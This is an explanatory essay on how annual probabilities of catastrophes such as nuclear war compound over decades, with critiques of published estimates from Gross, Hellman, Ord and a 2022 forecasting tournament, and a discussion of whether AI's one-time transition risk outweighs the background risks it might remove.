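# Compounding annual catastrophe risks, and whether AI lowers total risk

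## How an annual risk becomes a long-run probability

Estimates of catastrophic risk often state a chance per year, for example 1% for a nuclear war or a far smaller figure for a large asteroid impact. Compounding converts that yearly chance into the chance over a decade, a lifetime or a century. Flood planners and engineers use it for ordinary hazards, and scientists and philosophers apply it to threats to civilization. It also matters in the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because some people argue that AI's own risk is worth taking if AI would remove other risks. The long-run size of those other risks depends on how the yearly figures are compounded.

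In April 2026, the physicist David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, used an annual risk of nuclear war to estimate how long people have left. In *'The chances of you living 50 years are very small'*, an interview for Live Science, the journalist Tia Ghose asked him whether physicists would be closer to a unified theory of the forces of nature in fifty years. Gross answered that the listener's chances of living that long were "very small", and that because of the danger of nuclear war "you have about 35 years." He based this on a guess that nuclear war has a 2% chance of happening each year, which he called "not a rigorous estimate". He had doubled the 1% he remembered from earlier experts to account for lapsed arms treaties and new wars.

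Suppose for now that the 2% is right. The step from there to "35 years" is simple arithmetic, and Gross got it partly wrong.

### Compounding a yearly chance

The hazard rate, p, is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The survival probability, S(T), is the chance of getting through T years without the catastrophe. The cumulative risk, 1 − S(T), is the chance of at least one catastrophe in those T years.

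At a hazard rate of 2%, the chance of getting through the first year is 98%. To get through two years, the world must pass the first and then the second, which has a chance of 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. Each further year multiplies the result by 0.98 again. If the hazard rate is the same every year, then

S(T) = (1 − p)^T

This is the constant-rate model. It assumes that every year has the same known hazard rate, as if each year were a toss of the same weighted coin, which lands on "war" one time in fifty.

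For small hazard rates a handy approximation is

S(T) ≈ exp(−pT)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. It works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p when p is small. At 2% a year over a century, the approximation gives a survival probability of 13.5% and the exact formula gives 13.3%. The approximation also makes it plain that only the product of rate and time matters, so doubling the rate does the same thing as doubling the period.

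The table gives the survival probability for three hazard rates, with the cumulative risk in parentheses.

| Hazard rate | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 99.0% (1.0%) | 95.1% (4.9%) | 90.5% (9.5%) |
| 1% a year | 90.4% (9.6%) | 60.5% (39.5%) | 36.6% (63.4%) |
| 2% a year | 81.7% (18.3%) | 36.4% (63.6%) | 13.3% (86.7%) |

Adding up the annual risks, instead of multiplying the yearly chances of avoiding war, overstates the cumulative risk. At 2% a year, the risk over fifty years is about 64%, but the sum is 100%. The sum is the average number of wars if wars could recur at the same rate. That average can be one even though many possible futures contain no war, because others contain two or three. The error is small when the total is small. For example, 0.1% a year over a century adds up to 10%, while the true risk is 9.5%.

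The same formula applies to risks other than nuclear weapons. FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood*, a leaflet for homeowners, explains that a "1-in-100-year" flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, not that it arrives once a century. A house in such a flood zone has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) of flooding during a 30-year mortgage.

### Gross's thirty-five years

There is a real quantity close to 35 years in the constant-rate model. It is the median wait, the time by which the chance that the catastrophe has happened reaches one half. At 2% a year the survival probability is 50.3% after 34 years and 49.3% after 35, so the median is a little over 34 years. (A quick way to get there is to divide 69 by the rate in percent.)

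The mean wait is longer than the median. It is the sum of the chances that the world reaches the start of each successive year without a war: 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + ... This equals 1/p, or 50 years when p is 2%. The most likely year for the first war is the next one, at 2%, and each later year is slightly less likely than the one before, because a first war in that year requires peace in all earlier years. But some waits are very long, which raises the mean without changing the median. The wait exceeds a century in 13% of cases and two centuries in just under 2%.

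Gross's figure of 35 years is the median, but he labeled it as the mean. In the interview with Ghose he called it the "expected lifetime", which an explanatory note in the text defines as the average time until a nuclear war. He used the phrase "mean lifetime" in Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a 'theory of everything'*, where he compared the risk to an atom's radioactive decay. The comparison is a good one, but in radioactive decay the median is the half-life, and the mean lifetime is about 1.44 times as long.

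Gross was almost certainly computing medians, because he also gave a figure of 67 years for a 1% hazard rate, and the median wait at 1% is 69 years. A more charitable reading is that he meant the mean lifetime of a child who could also die of other causes, since he was talking to *Scientific American*'s interviewer about the lifetimes of the interviewer's two sons. For a newborn who would otherwise live to exactly 80 and would certainly die in a nuclear war, the mean lifetime at 2% a year is about 40 years, which is nearer to 35 than 50 is. But at 1% it is about 55 years, well below the 67 Gross gave.

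By the summer he was using the correct term, "half-life." The press release *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026) from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, an annual gathering of laureates and young scientists, quotes him on 1 July: "The half-life of civilization is 34 years." A 2% annual hazard rate does give a half-life of 34 years, but that calculation doesn't establish that civilization faces such a rate.

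The claim about fifty years does not hold after the correction. At 2% a year, the chance of fifty years without nuclear war is about 36%, which is worrying but too high to call "very small". For that chance to fall to 5%, the annual risk would have to be about 5.8%, nearly three times what Gross proposed. He also told Ghose that humanity's chance of living another hundred years is "very small" and its chance of living two hundred is "infinitesimal". The model gives 13% and 1.8%.

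In the constant-rate model, the median wait doesn't get shorter as years pass, so "You have about 35 years" is also misleading because it sounds like a countdown. If 2060 arrives without a nuclear war, the median wait from that date is again 34 years, as long as the hazard rate is still 2% and nobody has lowered their estimate of it after so many years without one.

A larger problem is that a nuclear war would not necessarily kill everyone. Gross told *Scientific American* that he was assuming a person would die if nuclear war occurred, and called this "a pretty safe assumption". Later in the same conversation he worried about a "small" nuclear war that would kill a few hundred million people. That contradicts his assumption, because a war that killed 300 million people would kill roughly one person in 27.

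The effects of a large nuclear war are less clear. In Our World in Data's *Nuclear weapons*, Max Roser describes the main danger as nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, darkens the sky for years and ruins harvests. He expects a large-scale war with today's arsenals to kill billions. He says it is unclear whether humanity could survive, and notes that researchers disagree about how likely extinction is.

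A person's chance of dying in a nuclear war is the chance that the war happens multiplied by the chance that they die if it does. An annual risk of 2% compounds to a 64% risk of nuclear war over fifty years. If such a war would kill half of all people, a given person's chance of dying in it within those fifty years is 32%. If it would kill one person in 27, their chance is a little over 2%. The compounding formula gives only the chance of war, so it can't determine where in this wide range the true figure lies.

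News reports skipped this step. NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, paraphrased Gross as warning that humanity "could face an existential catastrophe within roughly 35 years". An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The 35 years is the median time until a war, given a guessed 2% chance per year, but nobody labeled it as a median. Treating that war as an existential catastrophe also requires an assumption about deaths that Gross himself did not hold to.

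### What the calculation is good for

The method is still useful despite one careless use, mainly because it corrects the impression that a risk of 1% a year is small enough to forget about. The economist Alex Tabarrok used it this way in a 2021 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *What is the Probability of a Nuclear War?* He took a yearly risk of 1.17% from the researcher Luisa Rodriguez's survey of the evidence and applied it to a child born that day, with a life expectancy of 75 years. The child's chance of seeing a nuclear war came to nearly 60%. With a lower figure of 0.9%, based on the record of accidents, it was still about 50%. Tabarrok considered these lifetime probabilities extremely high but not implausible.

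The result depends on which wars are counted. Rodriguez estimated the risk of a war between the United States and Russia at 0.39% a year, which compounds to about 25% over the same 75 years. Unlike Gross, Tabarrok claimed only that a war would happen in the child's lifetime, not that the child would die in it, so his figure doesn't need the correction described above.

Roser later charted such cumulative probabilities. Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, shared the chart in *Cumulative probabilities for nuclear war* but cautioned readers not to take the numbers as highly exact. He called the chart "simply one way of showing that you need to think about cumulative risk." That seems to be about as much as the calculation can support.

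Much lower rates also matter over long periods. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a set of lecture slides, Matthew Bunn (2026), a Harvard Kennedy School professor who works on nuclear security, wrote, "Even a 1/1000 annual chance adds up over the long term". At that rate the cumulative risk is about 7% over a 75-year life, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Gross offered the same 0.1% as a goal, because it could give humanity a few hundred years to solve its other problems. The two uses are compatible, because 0.1% a year is a great improvement on 2% but still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war per century. How much of that risk a society should accept is a question of values.

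At any fixed hazard rate above zero, the probability of survival approaches zero over time. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons*, a guide to nuclear forecasting, says that the cumulative risk of nuclear use keeps growing for as long as the weapons exist, even if the annual risk stays low. The essay *What is existential security* applies the same reasoning to all existential risks together. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low, and concludes that achieving it requires the yearly risk either to keep trending downward or to settle at an extremely low level. At a constant risk of one in a million a year, though, the median wait for a catastrophe is about 693,000 years.

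The calculation also helps in answering people who won't put a number on nuclear war, or who say that because nothing like it has happened before, the chance over the next century is 50/50. Tabarrok's posts drew many such replies. Rob Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggested asking these people for three probabilities together: that of a total nuclear war in the next 100 years, that of one in the 100 years after that, and that of at least one in the whole 200 years. Anyone who answers "50/50" whenever a future event is unprecedented must give that answer all three times, which Wiblin says leads to a contradiction.

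The three answers give each century a 50% chance of war, and also a 50% chance of at least one war across both. They can all be true only if either both centuries have a war or neither does, which is implausible. If the two centuries are independent, the right answer to the third question is 75%.

Wiblin's questions show that probabilities for different periods constrain one another, so a person who names one has partly committed to the rest, though the questions do not reveal the true probability. Even a noncommittal guess of 50% over a century implies a yearly risk of 0.69% under the constant-rate model. That is a third of Gross's figure and not far below the accident-based figure that Tabarrok used.

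### State risk and transition risk

Compounding an annual risk suits only dangers that persist from year to year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished these from one-time dangers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives examples of both. A state risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous situation lasts. For example, while rival countries hold nuclear arsenals, every further year brings another chance of nuclear war. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, is one that humanity runs once, when it moves from one situation to another. McAleese's example is the creation of the first superintelligent AI, meaning a system much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field.

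Suppose that this transition carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. Ord estimates the existential risk from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) at about 10% for the 21st century, and McAleese finds this reasonable. Humanity would then have a 90% chance of surviving the transition whether it took place in 2030 or 2080, unless something about the transition itself had changed in the meantime. Compounding the 10% as a yearly rate over fifty years would instead give a survival chance of about 0.5%, which is the chance of surviving fifty separate transitions in a row.

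The error can also be harder to notice, as when someone converts "10% this century" into the equivalent yearly rate, about 0.1%, and projects that rate over three centuries to get a cumulative risk of 27%. That projection would be reasonable for a state risk. But if all the risk comes from one transition that happens this century, the total stays at 10% over any longer period.

Transition risks can compound with the number of transitions. If humanity had to get through four transitions, each with a 5% chance of disaster, the cumulative risk would be about 19%, whether they came in one decade or were spread over five. A single technology can bring both kinds of danger if the world that follows the transition has hazards of its own. McAleese's definition includes the strong assumption that, at least in the good case, it would not, because an aligned superintelligence, one that shares human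 aims, would be no threat itself and could eliminate all further risks.

*State vs. step risk*, on the EA Forum, points out that there is always a reason to end a state risk as early as possible, because each year of exposure adds to the total risk. With a transition risk, there is no general presumption for haste or delay. Delay may help if people use the time to prepare, or it may hurt, depending on the case.

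Building a superintelligence would mean accepting a transition risk, perhaps to escape the state risks of a world without one. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, he judged those state risks low relative to the transition risk from AI. Someone who took Gross's 2% as the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe would have to disagree, since five years of waiting would then carry a 9.6% risk, almost as much as the 10% risk of the transition. The comparison therefore depends on whether 2% is the right yearly figure for existential catastrophe, and whether it is right to compound it.

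### What the constant-rate model assumes

Using a yearly percentage in the formula requires several assumptions. One is that the percentage refers to the event people care about. "Nuclear war" can mean a single hostile detonation or an exchange of thousands of warheads, and a rate estimated for one will not apply to the other.

The calculation also assumes that the annual rate is known. A forecaster who puts 1% on nuclear war in the next twelve months is expressing a degree of belief, held with considerable ignorance, rather than a measured rate. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* describes extending such a one-year belief over a hundred years as an error its author has seen several times.

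The model also assumes that the rate stays constant, however long the period. This fits poorly with Gross's own views, because he thinks the rate has doubled in about thirty years and he campaigns for measures that would cut it by a factor of twenty.

Finally, the model assumes that the years are independent once the rate is given, and that the dangers don't affect one another, so a war could not make a pandemic or an AI disaster more likely. Several of Tabarrok's readers objected that the yearly probabilities are not independent. He agreed, but replied that this did not make the total risk smaller and could make it larger. Whether he was right depends on why the risks in different years are related.

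## Where the estimates come from and what they measure

Gross got his 2% by doubling a figure he remembered from other people. No two nuclear-armed countries have ever fought a nuclear war, so analysts can't estimate the risk by counting past cases. Some break the catastrophe into steps and count the steps that have happened. Others ask which rates would make the absence of such a war since 1945 too unlikely, or collect opinions. The resulting estimates differ by much more than any refinement of the compounding formula could change them.

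### Hellman's chain

In 2008, Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer, published what appears to be the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He used probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that splits an accident into a chain of steps and multiplies their probabilities.

Hellman's later book chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, illustrates the method with Concorde, the supersonic airliner. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000. The crash that month happened in four steps: a tire burst, the burst ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the plane down. Concorde tires had already failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. An analyst could have counted those incidents, estimated the probabilities of the remaining steps from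 fires on other aircraft, and recognized the danger before the crash.

Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his students, does the same for a nuclear war that begins with a crisis over Cuba. He counts three events between 1960 and 2010 that could have set off such a crisis, a rate of 6% a year. The United States placed missiles in Turkey from 1961, which helped bring on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In the 1980s President Reagan threatened to blockade Cuba again, which would have broken a promise that had helped end that crisis. An American plan for missile defenses in Eastern Europe came close, in Hellman's judgment, to provoking a new one.

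One of the three led to a major crisis, so he put the chance of that step at one third. For the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, he took a range of 10% to 50% from what participants in the 1962 crisis said about it. Multiplying gives

6% × 1/3 × (10% to 50%) = 0.2% to 1% a year

for the use of a nuclear weapon. He then allowed another 10% to 50% for the chance that first use grows into full-scale war, which brings the yearly rate for that down to between 0.02% and 0.5%. A modern nuclear power plant has a catastrophic failure rate below 0.0001% a year, so Hellman compared the danger to living among 200 to 5,000 of them.

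He calls these figures lower bounds because they leave out every route to nuclear war that doesn't involve Cuba. They would be lower bounds if the inputs were accurate, but an input that is too high can inflate the estimate by more than the omitted routes would add.

The number of initiating events cancels out of Hellman's estimate. Three events in fifty years, times one crisis in three events, is one crisis in fifty years, or 2% a year. If he had counted ten initiating events, the rate would have been 20% a year and the chance of a crisis one in ten, and the product would still be 2%. The first half of the chain therefore rests on a single crisis. Hellman later merged the two steps to leave less room for error and unconscious bias. A standard 95% confidence interval for something that happened once in fifty years runs from about 0.05% to 11% a year. His choice of Cuba was also not neutral,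 because the worst crisis had already occurred there.

The estimate of the chance that a crisis turns nuclear is weaker still, because it relies on recollections that disagree. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said one in a hundred. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled thinking there was no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because they didn't know about some of the dangers. Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and by one crewman's account a captain ordered his torpedo armed before another officer talked him down. Soviet troops on the island also had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an American invasion, which many of Kennedy's advisers wanted.

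This is a good reason to distrust Bundy's figure, but perhaps not to discard it. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, points out that Kennedy didn't know about the torpedo incident either, and that both men could have imagined such incidents when they gave their odds. Using Bundy's 1% in the chain lowers the yearly rate of nuclear use to 0.02%, a tenth of Hellman's lower figure. Hellman gives conflicting ranges for this input. Hellman's chapter gives the 2008 paper's range as 1% to 50%, but the handout has 10% to 50%, as does Blackman (2009), in *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think*, a Stanford summary of the work.

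There is hardly any evidence on the final step, from first use to full-scale war. Hellman thought Kennedy might already have meant full-scale war when he gave his odds, in which case the estimate should not include this step. Hellman included it to avoid looking alarmist.

### Bracketing the rate

Hellman later used a shorter method to estimate the risk of nuclear war in *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), where he and Vinton Cerf debated whether that risk needs to be quantified. Cerf, who co-designed the internet's core protocols, thought it didn't, so the estimate is Hellman's alone. Cerf considered any chance of a global nuclear exchange unacceptable and worried that people would twist a figure to suit their conclusions.

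Hellman argued that 10% a year was too high, because nuclear deterrence had lasted about sixty years without the weapons being used in war. He thought 0.1% was too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for roughly a thousand years before civilization would be expected to end. In that time he expected about ten crises as bad as the Cuban missile crisis and a hundred lesser ones, like the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. That left 1% a year as the nearest power of ten, which he took to cover anything from about 0.3% to 3%. William Perry, a former US secretary of defense with a doctorate in mathematics, later told Hellman that he agreed.

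The upper limit is well supported. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, calculates that if the risk of a major nuclear war were 10% a year, the chance of going sixty years without one would be one in 400.

The lower limit is a judgment about how dangerous crises are, so it has the same weakness as the earlier chain. Hellman puts the chance that a crisis like 1962's ends in full-scale war above 10%. At exactly 10%, the world would have a 35% chance of getting through ten such crises, so surviving ten would not rule out that figure. At Bundy's 1%, the chance of getting through ten would be 90%. One such crisis every sixty years, with a 10% to 50% chance of war each time, gives an annual risk of 0.17% to 0.83%. For the annual risk to reach 1%, a good part of it has to come from lesser crises or accidents, or major crises have to be more likely to end in war than assumed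 here.

The range of 0.3% to 3% also looks more precise than it is, because it only covers the numbers that round to 1% at the nearest power of ten. Hellman's arguments support at most the wider range of 0.1% to 10%, and they don't make 1% more likely than, say, 0.3%.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, he raised his estimate. He had compared the earlier risk to one round of Russian roulette every fifteen years, or about 1.2% a year. He now thought the world was playing a round every year the war went on, or about 17% a year. Three more years of war followed without nuclear use, which is weak evidence against the higher estimate because the chance of surviving three rounds is 58%.

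### What quiet decades show

Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads. By 2026, 71 years had passed without a nuclear war. The table gives the chance of going that long without one at various constant hazard rates.

| Hazard rate | Chance of 71 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 93% |
| 1% a year | 49% |
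| 2% a year | 24% |
| 3% a year | 12% |
| 10% a year | 0.06% |

The decades without a catastrophe are strong evidence against an annual risk of 10%, and some evidence against 3%. But they are little help in distinguishing 1% from 0.1%, because such a record is less than twice as likely at the lower rate, even though the two rates imply very different risks over a century. How much each year without a catastrophe should lower an estimate depends on what the estimator believed beforehand.

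Near misses are evidence about the risk, but people disagree about what they show. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss and says that in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge. Cerf also attributes surviving the near misses to sheer luck. But each one also ended with someone refusing to escalate, so a person who thinks officers and leaders reliably refuse will find the same list reassuring. Deciding between these readings requires some idea of how often such people would have escalated instead, and nobody knows that.

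Historical records can also understate the risk of disasters that can kill everyone, because only survivors can study the past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom described this effect in a 2010 paper, *Anthropic Shadow*. Suppose a disaster had a 50% chance of striking each of 100 planets, and the inhabitants of a struck planet had a 10% chance of surviving. On average, 50 planets would escape the disaster, 45 would lose everyone, and 5 would be struck but have survivors. Of the 55 planets with anyone left to study the past, only 5, or 9%, would have the disaster in their records. Observers who estimated the risk from those records would put it at 9% instead of 50%. If nobody ever survived, no observers would find the disaster in their records, however high the risk.

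For nuclear war, the size of the effect depends on how many people a war kills. If the chance of nuclear war were 2% a year, 24% of possible worlds would get through 71 years without one. If a war kills half of all people, then (ignoring births and repeated wars) about 38% of the people alive at the end live in those peaceful worlds. Peace is then a little less surprising than the 24% suggests, but it is still evidence against high rates. If a war kills 99% of people, 97% of those left alive are in peaceful worlds, so peace gives them almost no evidence about the rate. The record is therefore some evidence about the rate of ordinary nuclear wars, but almost none about the rate of wars that leave no one alive.

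Philosophers still disagree about whether this correction is right, because they disagree about whether one's own existence counts as evidence about the world. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but should still suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, being alive is evidence of living in a safe world, since safe worlds have more people in them. If one accepts this evidence, the correction cancels out and the figures in the table stand. One reply is that the prisoner existed before the shots and could wonder about the outcome, while someone born in 1990 could not have done so in 1962.

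Natural hazards have a much longer record. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years to limit how high the natural extinction rate could be. They concluded that the rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, because at that rate the chance of the species lasting so long would be less than one in a million. They also concluded that it is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, at which the chance would be 10%. The genus *Homo* is roughly ten times as old, and the same 10% calculation for it gives 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

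This bound covers natural dangers nobody has thought of, because it doesn't depend on knowing the causes. The authors considered survivorship bias and judged it unlikely to affect the result. One reason to agree is that people could have asked how likely extinction was when the species was only 20,000 years old. If natural extinction were common, most of those who asked would belong to young species, so finding oneself in an old one is evidence that it is rare. But the bound doesn't cover nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI, which humanity has lived with for a few decades at most.

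### Nuclear use, nuclear war and extinction

People who quote a "risk of nuclear war" may mean the use of one weapon, a war between major powers, or human extinction. Hellman distinguishes the first two in his handout. In his later chapter, he uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably, though he admits that a nuclear war could stay limited.

Surveys often ask about the mildest of these events. In 2005 the office of US Senator Richard Lugar asked experts for the chance of an attack with a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world within ten years, including one by terrorists. According to Scouras, the 79 answers ran from 0 to 100%, and the most common range, 1% to 9%, had only 18. He observes that the true probability lies in only one of the ranges, so most of the experts must have been wrong. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack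 on an American or European city at 20% a year. If he was right, there was only an 11% chance that the next ten years would pass without one, as they did.

The 80,000 Hours profile of nuclear risk puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at roughly 20% to 50%, and the existential risk from nuclear war at around 0.01%. On these figures, a nuclear war would have roughly a 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,000 chance of being an existential catastrophe. The table lists these figures beside Hellman's for Cuban crises, compounded over a century.

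| Event | Source | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon used in a crisis over Cuba | Hellman | 18–63% in a century |
| Full-scale war from a crisis over Cuba | Hellman | 2–39% in a century |
| Nuclear war of any size | 80,000 Hours | 20–50% in a century |
| Nuclear war that kills over a tenth of humanity | 80,000 Hours | about 10% by 2100 |
| Existential catastrophe from nuclear war | 80,000 Hours | about 0.01% in a century |

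The figure in the last row is low partly because there are too few nuclear weapons to kill everyone directly. An 800-kiloton warhead, a common Russian size, would kill nearly everyone within 2.5 kilometers. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates that it would take 175,000 such warheads to cover the world's urban land, and about 12,000 warheads of all sizes exist. Nuclear winter could kill far more people than the explosions, but climate modelers disagree about how severe it would be. For a war with a hundred small warheads, one group finds cooling of 1 to 2°C, while researchers at Los Alamos find 0 to 0.5°C. Even a scientist from the more pessimistic group put the chance that the group's worst-case scenario would kill everyone at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

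The 0.01% also covers outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent collapse or a lasting tyranny after a nuclear war. 80,000 Hours guesses that these effects are no more likely to end humanity's prospects than the war itself. This is the least certain part of the estimate, because the only war in which nuclear weapons have been used involved just two bombs.

Scouras goes further and denies that nuclear war is an existential risk. He lists the mechanisms people have feared in turn since 1942, including ignition of the atmosphere, worldwide fallout, destruction of the ozone layer and nuclear winter, and sees "no credible scenario in which humans do not survive". His case is strongest for present arsenals. Toby Ord also knows of no established way for an all-out war with today's weapons to cause extinction, but he expects the arsenals to grow, perhaps greatly.

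### Estimates by cause

The best-known estimates are in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). They give the chance of an existential catastrophe from each cause over the next hundred years, and Ord warned that any of them could easily be off by a factor of three. They are his considered judgments, and only those for natural risks are based on anything like a measured frequency.

Two years later, in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 experts in subjects such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Participants first gave their probabilities individually, then argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organizers also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. They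 defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median expert 6%. For a catastrophe, the medians were 9% and 20%. Months of discussion did little to bring the groups' estimates closer. The table compares Ord's figures with the main medians for extinction.

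| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe in a century | Experts, extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 0.0001% | | |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 0.01% | | |
| All natural causes except disease | 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | | |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | | |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | | |
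| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Other foreseen human-made risks | 2% | | |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 3.3% | | |
| AI (for Ord, unaligned AI) | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |
| All causes | about 17% | 6% | 1% |

The columns measure slightly different things. Ord's figures include existential catastrophes that people survive, so his should be somewhat higher even if everyone agreed on the risk of extinction. That can't explain most of the gap on engineered pandemics, where his estimate is more than 300 times the superforecasters'.

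About four years after the book came out, Ord reviewed its estimates without issuing new numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions path no longer looked likely and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because of the war in Ukraine and the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction. None of the estimates had changed much compared with how coarsely he had rounded them.

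In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a report on threats to health this century. It singled out two of its 17 threats as having "extinction potential": nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious AI, including its use to build biological weapons. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the commission had no historical record to model, so it took its extinction probabilities from the 2022 tournament. Its figures for AI, 0.4% and 3%, are therefore the forecasts already in the table, not independent support for them. They also don't match the category of malicious AI well, because the forecasters had estimated extinction from AI in general, including systems that act against everyone's wishes.

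The commission left asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes off its list because they are so unlikely before 2100. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) adds that the commission left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in living things, which some scientists fear could escape natural defenses. The commission considered it too early to put a number on that danger. A reader of the list therefore can't tell whether a danger is missing because it is very unlikely or because its probability is unknown.

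### Much lower and much higher figures

The researcher Vasco Grilo thinks nearly all of these numbers are far too high. He estimates the risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion a year. Ord's 0.1% a century is about 1 in 100,000 a year, more than a million times higher. Grilo modeled how much soot a nuclear war would send into the upper atmosphere and how much food people could still grow, then assumed that even a food shortage would cause extinction only one time in a million. As a check, he took the 33 deadliest years of conflict from 1400 to 2000 and extended the trend in deaths to a war that kills everyone. This gave about 2 in 10 billion a year, which is higher than his nuclear estimate but still very small.

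One objection is that such a low figure requires extreme confidence in the model. If someone gives Grilo's estimate 99% weight and Ord's 1%, the average is about 1 in 10 million a year, some 17,000 times Grilo's figure, and nearly all of it comes from Ord's estimate. Grilo replies that a model whose predictions are far out of line with the record of past wars may not deserve even 1%. He gives the analogy that humans having existed for about a million years does not mean there is a one-in-a-million chance of someone growing as tall as the distance to the Sun.

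That reply works for heights, which have a known distribution and a physical mechanism that explains it. It is less convincing for wars, because most of the years in his data came before nuclear weapons. A trend fitted to wars that killed at most a few percent of humanity also may not hold for one that kills everyone. Grilo is still probably right that extinction from present arsenals is much less likely than the round figure of 1 in 1,000. In the tournament, 10 of 161 forecasters put the risk at exactly zero.

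Recent public estimates for AI, by contrast, have been higher. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Anderson notes that this is more than three times what the tournament's AI experts gave for the rest of the century. Elon Musk has put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but that could include outcomes well short of extinction, so his figure is not comparable with Hubinger's.

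The tournament's participants made their AI forecasts before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and they underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and the experts about 9%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July 2025. This error doesn't show that the participants were wrong about extinction, but it makes the superforecasters' track record a weaker reason to prefer their 0.4% estimate.

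Hubinger's estimate may reflect selection bias, because people who already think AI is very dangerous are more likely to go into alignment research. But he knows the systems far better than the 2022 forecasters did. The range of estimates, from below 1% to above 10%, seems hard to narrow on present evidence. Most of this risk is a transition risk, so it does not compound from year to year.

### The risk that remains without AI

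The background risk is the risk from all causes other than AI. Ord's figures for those causes combine to about 9% over a century if the causes are independent. Engineered pandemics contribute 3.3 percentage points, more than any other named cause. Unforeseen technologies contribute another 3.3 points, though that figure is a guess about things nobody has thought of yet. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together contribute 0.3 points.

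The tournament's experts also ranked engineered pandemics as the largest risk other than AI, and put the risk from nuclear war at about half that. The superforecasters put the risk from nuclear war at seven times the risk from engineered pandemics, and saw very little background risk of any kind. Whether engineered disease dominates the background risk therefore depends on which group's judgment one accepts.

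Estimates of natural risk agree much more closely. Ord's 0.01% per century for asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars is close to both tournament medians and to the bound from two million years of survival. Hellman, writing about nuclear war, puts the chance of an asteroid large enough to cause extinction at 1 in 100 million per year, which compounds to Ord's asteroid estimate of one in a million per century. On these figures, a perfect defense against asteroids would lower the background risk by 0.0001 percentage points per century.

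## Why doubt about the rate improves the long-run odds

Published estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war run from 0.0001% to 7%. Both extremes come from the same study, one of eight sources that *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (Graves, 2019) tabulates from a literature review by Simon Beard, a Cambridge researcher. Graves rules out a constant 7% because the world has gone so long without a nuclear war, but the remaining range is still very wide.

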